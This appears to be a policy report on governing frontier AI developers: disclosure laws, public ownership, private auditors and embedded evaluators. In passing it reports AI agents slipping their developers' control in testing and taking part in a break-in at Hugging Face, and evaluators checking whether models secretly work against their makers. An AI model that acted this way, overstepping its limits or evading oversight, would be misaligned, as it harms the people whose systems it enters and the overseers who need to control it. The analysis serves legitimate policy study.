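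| Law | Developers covered | Main disclosures | Who can demand more | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use risks, critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney general, using general investigative powers | $1 million per violation |
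| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same computing threshold, with heavier duties for large developers | Safety protocols, ownership details, critical incidents within 72 hours | New state office, through its rules, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; heavier duties for systemic risk | Technical documentation, a training-data summary, serious incidents for systemic-risk models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

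The New York penalties are those reported in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* when Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the same amount.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the 2026 Medicare incident, in which the agent ran on an unreleased model. The Commission would have a stronger claim to authority over that year's Hugging Face attack, which involved one released model and one unreleased one. This gap matters because the industry's most dangerous work may happen before release.

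California has gone further by relying on older law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a request for information from 15 states. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena in October and sued the following month for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted letters, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that this figure is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed attacks.

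OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has. No court had ruled on the claims when Bonta filed them. Thierer could fairly cite the case as proof that general law applies to AI developers. But the complaint took four months and a dispute over subpoenas, and a regulator with a clear right to inspect records could have started inspecting them in July.

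Further laws may follow. In November, Congress was considering a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and the Australian government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these laws use computing power to decide which models, and so which developers, they cover. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this is a poor way to find dangerous activity. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, so some of its ability came from computing power used after training.

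Even counting the training operations is difficult. A regulator has to decide whether to include failed runs and the operations used to generate synthetic training data. Two states could decide differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered. A threshold based directly on dangerous behaviour would be worse in one respect, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for that behaviour.

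Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI R&D in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous. Drugs change much less once they are on sale, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

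The 2026 incidents support this proposal. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on the tests. A regulator that examined each model separately could easily miss a failure of that kind. It could also miss a stolen training method, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or a board that quietly abolished its own controls. SB 53 already takes this approach in part by requiring large developers to describe their internal governance and security.

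A spending threshold would also cover well-funded laboratories that escape SB 53's heavier duties because they have no revenue. It would miss a small team that built something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by adapting a freely available model, and companies would have some incentive to classify research spending as something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose which companies to regulate but leave open what those companies should have to do, so legislators would still have to set the duties for the regulator to enforce.

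### When developers ask for rules

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal controls, and presented state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. In October, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches there too.

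One can read this as a sincere warning. OpenAI had just discovered that it could lose track of its own agents, and its proposal addresses the gap left by SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The monitoring would cost money, and a company worried only about appearances could have asked for something much vaguer. If rivals skip the same precautions, only a law can make them bear the same costs.

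The timing also suits OpenAI, which made the request a few weeks after the break-in, when legislators were likely to tighten the rules anyway. Engadget calls the request a surprising reversal because the company had opposed California's legislation in 2024. The incumbency objection applies here too, because OpenAI was already paying for its own extensive monitoring and a legal requirement would fall harder on competitors that weren't. A national standard could also replace stricter state laws, depending on how Congress wrote it.

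If Bonta's allegations are true, they are evidence against OpenAI's sincerity, since the company would have been resisting a public body's questions while calling for more public rules. Still, corporate lobbying usually has mixed motives, and a self-interested company can propose a good law. Requiring developers to monitor their models during tests would help regardless of what OpenAI hopes to gain. However, its proposal covers what companies must monitor and secure, and would give regulators no new power to demand company records. Supporting that power would be better evidence that OpenAI wants to be accountable, because it would mean giving up control over which questions it answers.

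## The case for public ownership or a public alternative

Much of the appeal of public ownership is the leverage it gives the state over managers, but the proposals would give the public very different amounts of power. The most radical would have the state take over the leading laboratories. Senator Bernie Sanders would give the state half the shares, with votes and board seats. A milder plan would give it a small stake and a share of any profits. Others would leave the companies alone and have the government build its own model.

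### Taking over the laboratories

Khanna was answering two economists, Taimur Baig of the bank DBS and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund. In May 2026 they argued for treating parts of the AI industry like nuclear weapons and central banks. They gave three reasons, according to a summary in the Business Times. Advanced models could help someone disrupt a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. A few companies are gaining economic power that they can turn into political power. The public also paid for much of the early research and produced the training data, so it deserves part of the return.

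In an ordinary nationalisation, a law transfers the shares to the state, the old owners receive compensation, and the government appoints a new board. For frontier AI companies, the compensation would be enormous. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports a recent valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic alone.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and proposes that the government use the Defense Production Act to take over AI companies without paying for them. That Korean War-era law lets a president make companies put government orders first. It is much less clearly suited to acquiring a whole company, and the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman's plan would probably need new legislation and would still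 face a long court fight.

Ackerman wrote the piece because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a call to bail out the industry. The mistake is understandable, since a state that buys a loss-making company also takes on its debts and lawsuits. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, suspects OpenAI and Anthropic favour government intervention partly to shed legal liabilities. Neither company has asked for nationalisation. But Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely.

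Ackerman's best argument is that most people can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether warnings of extinction are sincere or a sales pitch. An inspector with a right to enter could resolve much of that uncertainty without the state owning anything. The argument that nationalisation would reduce concentrated power has a similar gap, because a government that owned every leading laboratory would hold more power than any of the few executives who run them now.

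### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Baig and Annett rely on the comparison with nuclear technology, where inspection works because a bomb needs a scarce physical material. An inspector can measure how much uranium enters an enrichment plant and how much leaves, and a shortfall suggests someone has diverted some.

Parts of AI development are physical too. The chips that train a frontier model need a lot of electricity and cooling. Under one test in Senator Sanders's bill, a site counts as an AI data centre if it is over 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks designed for at least 20 kilowatts each. An official could check most of that from a site visit and the electricity records, but the visit wouldn't show what the chips were computing. The same building could be used to train a model that designs viruses or to answer customers' questions about tax, and the official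 would need the company's code, logs and staff to tell which.

The trained model is harder to track because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Nobody can contain the models that have already spread.

The comparison therefore supports strict control of large training runs and unreleased models, but it doesn't show that the state has to own them. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences, with government inspectors on site. A frontier model resembles a weapon in the harm it could do, but like a power station, it has millions of ordinary customers. Supporters of nationalisation need to explain why licensing and inspection are enough for a reactor but not for a laboratory. They could answer that models change every few months and inspectors would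 fall behind, but officials appointed to run a nationalised laboratory would have the same trouble.

### Half the shares for the public

U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that this would include Nvidia and Tesla (the payment would be yearly, not monthly). Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

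Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury, without payment, until the Treasury held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5. Whenever the company later issued more shares, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury.

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and choose directors. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes the candidates for the commission as coming from "bipartisan" lists. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up those lists, and both may belong to the president's party. However, no more than four commissioners may come from one party, and the president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

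The directors they choose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. Reason objects that a company acting against its financial interests can't be expected to stay profitable, so the fund would fail. This is a serious objection to the promised payments but a weaker one to the safety case, because directors can't stop a profitable release unless they are allowed to reduce the company's profits.

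The bill justifies the tax by calling AI "a public resource" built on humanity's books, code, research and conversations. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* adds that companies often took this material without consent, and that public co-ownership would offer some compensation. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) replies that "influence does not create ownership", since every new technology borrows from older ones.

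The public's contribution to training data is a decent reason to pay people but a weak reason to give them control. A novelist whose books helped train a model may deserve a royalty, but she has no special claim to decide how a company tests it. The public's contribution also doesn't justify setting its share at half, or paying only Americans for work done by people around the world. The case for votes and board seats has to depend mainly on the dangers of AI and the concentration of power.

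BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, the day Sanders introduced it, and had seen no further action as of mid-August. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### What 5 and 50 per cent would give the public

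The small-stake proposal has more influential supporters. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Masnick, 2026) cites a CNBC report from July that OpenAI had proposed a 5 per cent government holding. President Trump has spoken of making the public "essentially a partner". According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Trump's Treasury secretary would use such shares to fund accounts for children, while his commerce secretary prefers a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). The two plans differ over who should get the money, but neither, as reported, would give anyone a right to question the companies.

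Suppose, for example, that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, one day pays $10 billion in dividends, and that the United States has 340 million people.

| | 5 per cent, without votes | 50 per cent under Senator Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public's shares | $48 billion | $483 billion |
| Public's part of the dividend | $500 million, or about $1.50 a person | $5 billion, or about $15 a person |
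| Shareholder votes | None | Half |
| Directors | None | As many as the shares can elect |
| What officials learn | What the company tells investors | Board papers, through their directors |
| What citizens learn | What the company publishes | Also how the commission votes, every quarter |

Neither stake would produce much cash soon, because Anthropic and OpenAI are still losing money. Senator Sanders promises more than $1,000 a person a year, based on taking 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund, or $350 billion. He told reporters that the money would come from dividends, which companies normally pay to all their shareholders. For the fund to receive $350 billion on its half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. Under the bill, payments can't require the fund to sell shares, so without dividends there would be little to distribute.

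A 5 per cent stake wouldn't give the state much influence even if it carried votes, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A stake with half the votes could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one if every other shareholder voted against it, although many small investors never vote. It is less clear how the bill would treat the special stock with which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors. The bill requires new shares in every class, so the commission would presumably receive as much of that stock as the Trust holds, and the two could then deadlock over who sits on the board.

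Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't usually vote on whether to release a model, so the government's directors would matter more than its votes. They could make the company accountable to officials by asking for test results, calling managers in to explain an incident and, with enough allies, replacing the chief executive.

Citizens would learn much less. The commission would have to report each year on positions taken in the boardroom, but it couldn't reveal "material nonpublic information", meaning undisclosed facts that could affect an investor's decision. That would often include a serious safety failure. The reporting requirement also seems to be misdrafted. It applies to commissioners who serve on company boards, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on them, so read literally, the requirement applies to nobody.

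A dividend alone fails all five questions in the accountability test. Recipients can't demand explanations or documents from the developer, judge its managers or impose penalties. Alaska has paid its residents from oil revenue for decades, including $1,702 each in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, but the payment doesn't entitle them to question an oil company about a leaking pipeline. It may even make them less willing to ask, if the answer could lead to costs that reduce next year's payment.

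A government can also gain power over a company without a large investment. Reason describes the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the federal government unusual power over the company's operations. A golden share is a special share that usually carries a veto, regardless of how much of the profits it carries. A government that mainly wanted to stop dangerous releases could seek such a veto and leave the dividends to investors, but it would have to explain to the public how it used the veto.

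### Owning and regulating at once

Kalash's warning that a state may go easy on a company it partly owns applies when the government buys from the company or enforces competition law, as well as when it regulates. The temptation grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a regulator orders a delay that cuts Anthropic's value by 4 per cent, or about $39 billion. A government with a 5 per cent stake loses about $2 billion on paper, and one with half the shares loses about $19 billion. Fines also become weaker. If a half-owned company pays $1 billion to the Treasury, the public bears half of the cost through its shares.

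A company can exploit this conflict. Kalash suggests that a small public stake could serve as "political insurance", because giving up a little equity may cost the company less than harsh regulation or a competition case. He would therefore allow no exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules, and no preference in government contracts. He would also limit or suspend the state's voting rights.

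These rules would help, but suspending the votes would remove the main way to use the stake to hold the company accountable. A fund built to Kalash's design could share profits fairly, but a separate regulator would still have to question the company.

Senator Sanders keeps the votes and tries to deal with the conflict through the commissioners' independence. He says that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", and a government with shares in every leading developer could in theory make them all slow down together, so none would lose customers by going first. But his bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. A joint pause might well break that rule, and if so, Congress or a regulator would still have to order one.

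### A public model beside the private ones

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would avoid the conflict over shares by having the government develop AI itself. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes a federal programme, with political oversight and public input, that would train models for anyone to build on. The government wouldn't have to own chip factories, data centres or consumer products, but it would control the models' design and training, which it can't do when it buys a private model.

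A public model would compete with private ones. Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares it with public roads and the postal service, and hopes it would set a baseline for price, quality and ethics that companies would have to match. This could help a school that can't afford a private model or doesn't trust one. A public model would do little to stop a private laboratory from running a dangerous experiment, because it wouldn't make the laboratory accountable to anyone new.

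Cost is the obvious objection. In 2023, Schneier and Nathan Sanders estimated that the computing for a single training run cost more than $100 million, and frontier models have become far more expensive since. Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that most of the money would go on duplicating the industry's infrastructure. He was criticising a Vanderbilt University report that called for public provision from chips to applications, so his objection is weaker against a government that rents its data centres. But renting would probably make the public model depend on some of the companies it was supposed to counterbalance.

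Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, thinks hiring would be harder still. He argues that experts need competitive pay, but also a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, which a government can't simply buy. The problem affects every proposal that needs the state to understand frontier models. If the state nationalised a laboratory, it would acquire the computers but could immediately lose the researchers. Senator Sanders's commission would have to judge the leading developers, but it couldn't pay its staff more than the lowest of the five federal grades for senior officials.

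Lockwood's own examples provide part of an answer. The Department of Energy owns national laboratories such as Oak Ridge but pays contractors to run them, and those contractors have worked with computer companies for decades. A public model could begin at these laboratories, with better pay than the civil service offers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that it might be less capable than the best private models, but it might still be good enough for many schools and small businesses. Working on it would also teach people how to build and test models, and some of them might later inspect private ones.

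## The case for private rule-writers and auditors under public supervision

Under co-regulation, the state sets the goals and licenses private bodies to write the rules and inspect frontier models. Supporters hope these bodies could pay experts market salaries and update rules faster than a legislature can. The risk of losing their licence would discourage them from being lenient with developers.

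### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Suppose a government wants to reduce how often AI agents break into other people's computers. It sets a target, such as a maximum number of break-ins per million hours of agent activity. It then licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits, and requires each developer to hire one. Each regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and monitors its clients' work. One might require a certain kind of sealed test environment, while another might supply its own monitoring software. The government tracks the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

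Developers can pick the cheapest or least disruptive regulator, but every regulator has to reach the same target, so they aren't meant to compete over how well they serve the public. Hadfield and Clark's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators could tailor their services to different countries' targets, so governments wouldn't have to agree on common rules first.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their idea and predicts that competing private bodies will discover new ways of regulating, partly because AI agents would let a small team do far more work. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in provides some early, discouraging evidence about relying on agents for such work. The outside investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt,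 later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Agents are improving quickly, so this problem may shrink.

Targets work best when failures are common enough to count. A government could compare regulators by how often their clients suffer break-ins, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to compare them on the worst risks. It would have to judge them by the tests they run, and those tests are still weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour in other settings. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

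### How California's legal shield disappeared

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, as the old versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the state attorney general would have approved at least one of these organizations, for three years at a time. Each would have written its own plan for testing and certifying AI models, and the attorney general could not have modified the plan.

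The bill also allowed the attorney general to revoke a body's approval if its plan was materially misleading, if it systematically ignored the plan or lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

Certification would have given anyone sued over injury or property damage from the model a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the approved bodies. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, and so did the California Chamber of Commerce, which found its criteria too vague.

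The legal benefit shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) covers the May 2025 version, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) covers the January 2026 version. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What certification or an audit does in court |
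|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No defence or presumption |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No defence or presumption, but an audit counts as relevant evidence |

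The remaining benefit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The injured person could presumably use the same audit, for example if it found a fault that the developer then ignored. Consumer lawyers pointed out in 2025 that courts could already weigh compliance with safety standards, so the clause may add little.

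The private bodies lost power too, because the bill would have made them regulators and the law only recognises them as auditors. They now propose their own methods when they apply to become "independent verification organizations", instead of writing certification plans that the state can't change. The agency sets the criteria and identifies standards, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency has until January 2028 to do this and to develop procedures for suspending a body or ending its designation. Developers don't have to hire a verification organization.

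CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second law the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The bill set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under other state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). According to LegiList's *AB 1405*, a summary of the bill before it passed, an auditor could not audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months, disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances, or retaliate against whistleblowers. Registration therefore concerns an auditor's conduct, while designation under SB 813 is a judgement about its expertise, and neither gives an auditor the right to enter a laboratory.

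### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 warned of a "race to the bottom", because certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Suppose two licensed auditors offer to certify the same model for the same fee. The thorough one takes three months and the quick one takes one, and each month of delay costs the developer $20 million. The model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident after the thorough audit and a 6 per cent chance after the quick one. The developer expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage.

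| | Thorough auditor | Quick auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of delay | $60 million | $20 million |
| Expected damage | $10 million | $60 million |
| Expected cost to the developer | $63 million | $28 million |
| Expected cost to everyone, including the developer | $72 million | $82 million |

The thorough audit costs society $10 million less than the quick one, but the developer saves $35 million by choosing the quick one. The thorough auditor then has to cut its tests or lose the client. Under the first version of SB 813, the developer would have saved even more, $40 million, because a certified developer would have paid for none of the damage. A developer that had to pay for all of the damage would choose the thorough auditor on its own.

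Hadfield and Clark would rely on the government to catch the quick auditor when its clients missed the target. But if that auditor certified ten models, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that none of them caused an accident, so its record might look perfect for years.

California's signed law gives developers so little benefit from an audit that they have less reason to shop around for an auditor, but also less reason to be audited at all. A legal duty to be audited, such as the one in Illinois, solves that problem but makes the choice of auditor important again.

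### How the state could change the auditors' incentives

The state could assign auditors at random so that developers couldn't reward a lenient auditor by choosing it. But random assignment needs a decent number of competent auditors, and Fathom told legislators in 2025 that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify. If there were three auditors and one was lenient, it would still audit about a third of the models.

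An auditor paid by a developer may want to please it, even if the developer didn't choose the auditor. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, from which the state would pay auditors a fixed fee. New York already finances its new AI office through a shared charge on large developers. SB 813 lets auditors take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company can still reward the auditor for one by hiring it again the next year.

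Redoing some audits would make leniency easier to detect. If a state team redid one audit in ten, chosen at random after the auditor had reported, an auditor that certified ten models would have a 65 per cent chance of having at least one audit redone. The state could then find a bad audit before anyone got hurt. However, it would need its own experts, and private auditors were supposed to reduce that need. The Judiciary Committee doubted that the attorney general's office could continuously monitor the certifiers.

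Auditors could also be made liable for part of the damage when they carelessly approve a dangerous model. Under the 2025 bill, the worst penalty for a careless certifier was losing its approval. But even a small share of the damages from a $1 billion accident could bankrupt the nonprofits that now evaluate frontier models. They would need insurance, and an insurer might inspect their methods before covering them. Liability could also drive good auditors away or lead them to write reports too cautious to be useful.

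Economists have tested random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks together on pollution auditors in India. SB 813 requires none of these and creates no new liability for auditors.

### Who gets inside the laboratories

For now, developers decide who evaluates them. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensated assessors with money or subsidised computing, regardless of what they found, and reviewed their drafts for confidential or risky information.

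In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings.

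The consulting firm Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over published reports because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

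Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much more generous terms for METR, though other evaluators get less. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may then describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

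OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, goes through the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own reports, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Narrow questions about biological risk | What Anthropic permits |
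| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

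METR has a narrower task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. thezvi welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise, which seems right. The teams are working on short pilots and have no access to OpenAI's internal chat system. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a team and choose which employees the team may interview.

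Apollo can't publish what it learns from those interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. While OpenAI was finalising the contracts, it fired three employees for mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

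Evaluators that take no fee may still depend on the developer. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

Charitable funding creates other ties. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces money and staff moving between evaluators, AI companies and a small circle of donors. In *Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's conflict-of-interest rules overlook pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from softening its findings in the hope of being invited back. He calls the resulting evaluations captured, a stronger claim than his evidence of conflicts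 of interest supports.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR may well have nearly as much access as they do, but a bank inspector works for a public authority and the bank can't choose someone else. Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. METR can question the company and publish a harsh judgement, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything. California could designate METR as a verification organisation under SB 813, but the law wouldn't require Anthropic or OpenAI to give it access.

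## Whether companies keep the promises they make voluntarily

METR's access to Anthropic depends on a promise that Anthropic could withdraw, and evaluators' access to OpenAI will depend on a similar promise from OpenAI once their contracts run out. Defenders of private control expect companies to keep such promises because customers, investors and courts punish companies that break them, while supporters of binding law expect companies to drop them when they become expensive. The evidence goes back to 2023, when most of the American industry made a set of promises to President Biden's White House.

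### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers before release and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and mark AI-made audio and images. Finally, they promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

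The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could sign it without committing to anything for its next model. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, but neither version assigned anyone to check whether companies complied.

Journalists at MIT Technology Review made the first serious attempt to check, in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). They asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. The magazine rated their progress on testing as "good" and said information sharing needed more work. Overall, it found better testing and watermarking but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by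 which they are evaluated".

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

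OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple, which had signed last, had 4. The average was 16, or 53 per cent, but it varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | What the companies had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Several companies scored full marks because they made no such models |
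| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported abilities, but only five reported safety tests |
| Research harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the commitment |
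| Work on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect models from theft | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir no points for security in the text but full marks in the table of results.

The scores are highest where keeping the promise helps sell the product. Every company advertises what its model can do, so the promise to report abilities required nothing extra. A published safety test can put customers off, and most companies hadn't published one.

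A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The journalists rated testing "good" while the academics gave it 35 per cent, partly because the journalists accepted what six large companies told them and the academics wanted documents from all 16. Among the seven original signatories, the academics' average for testing was still only 57 per cent.

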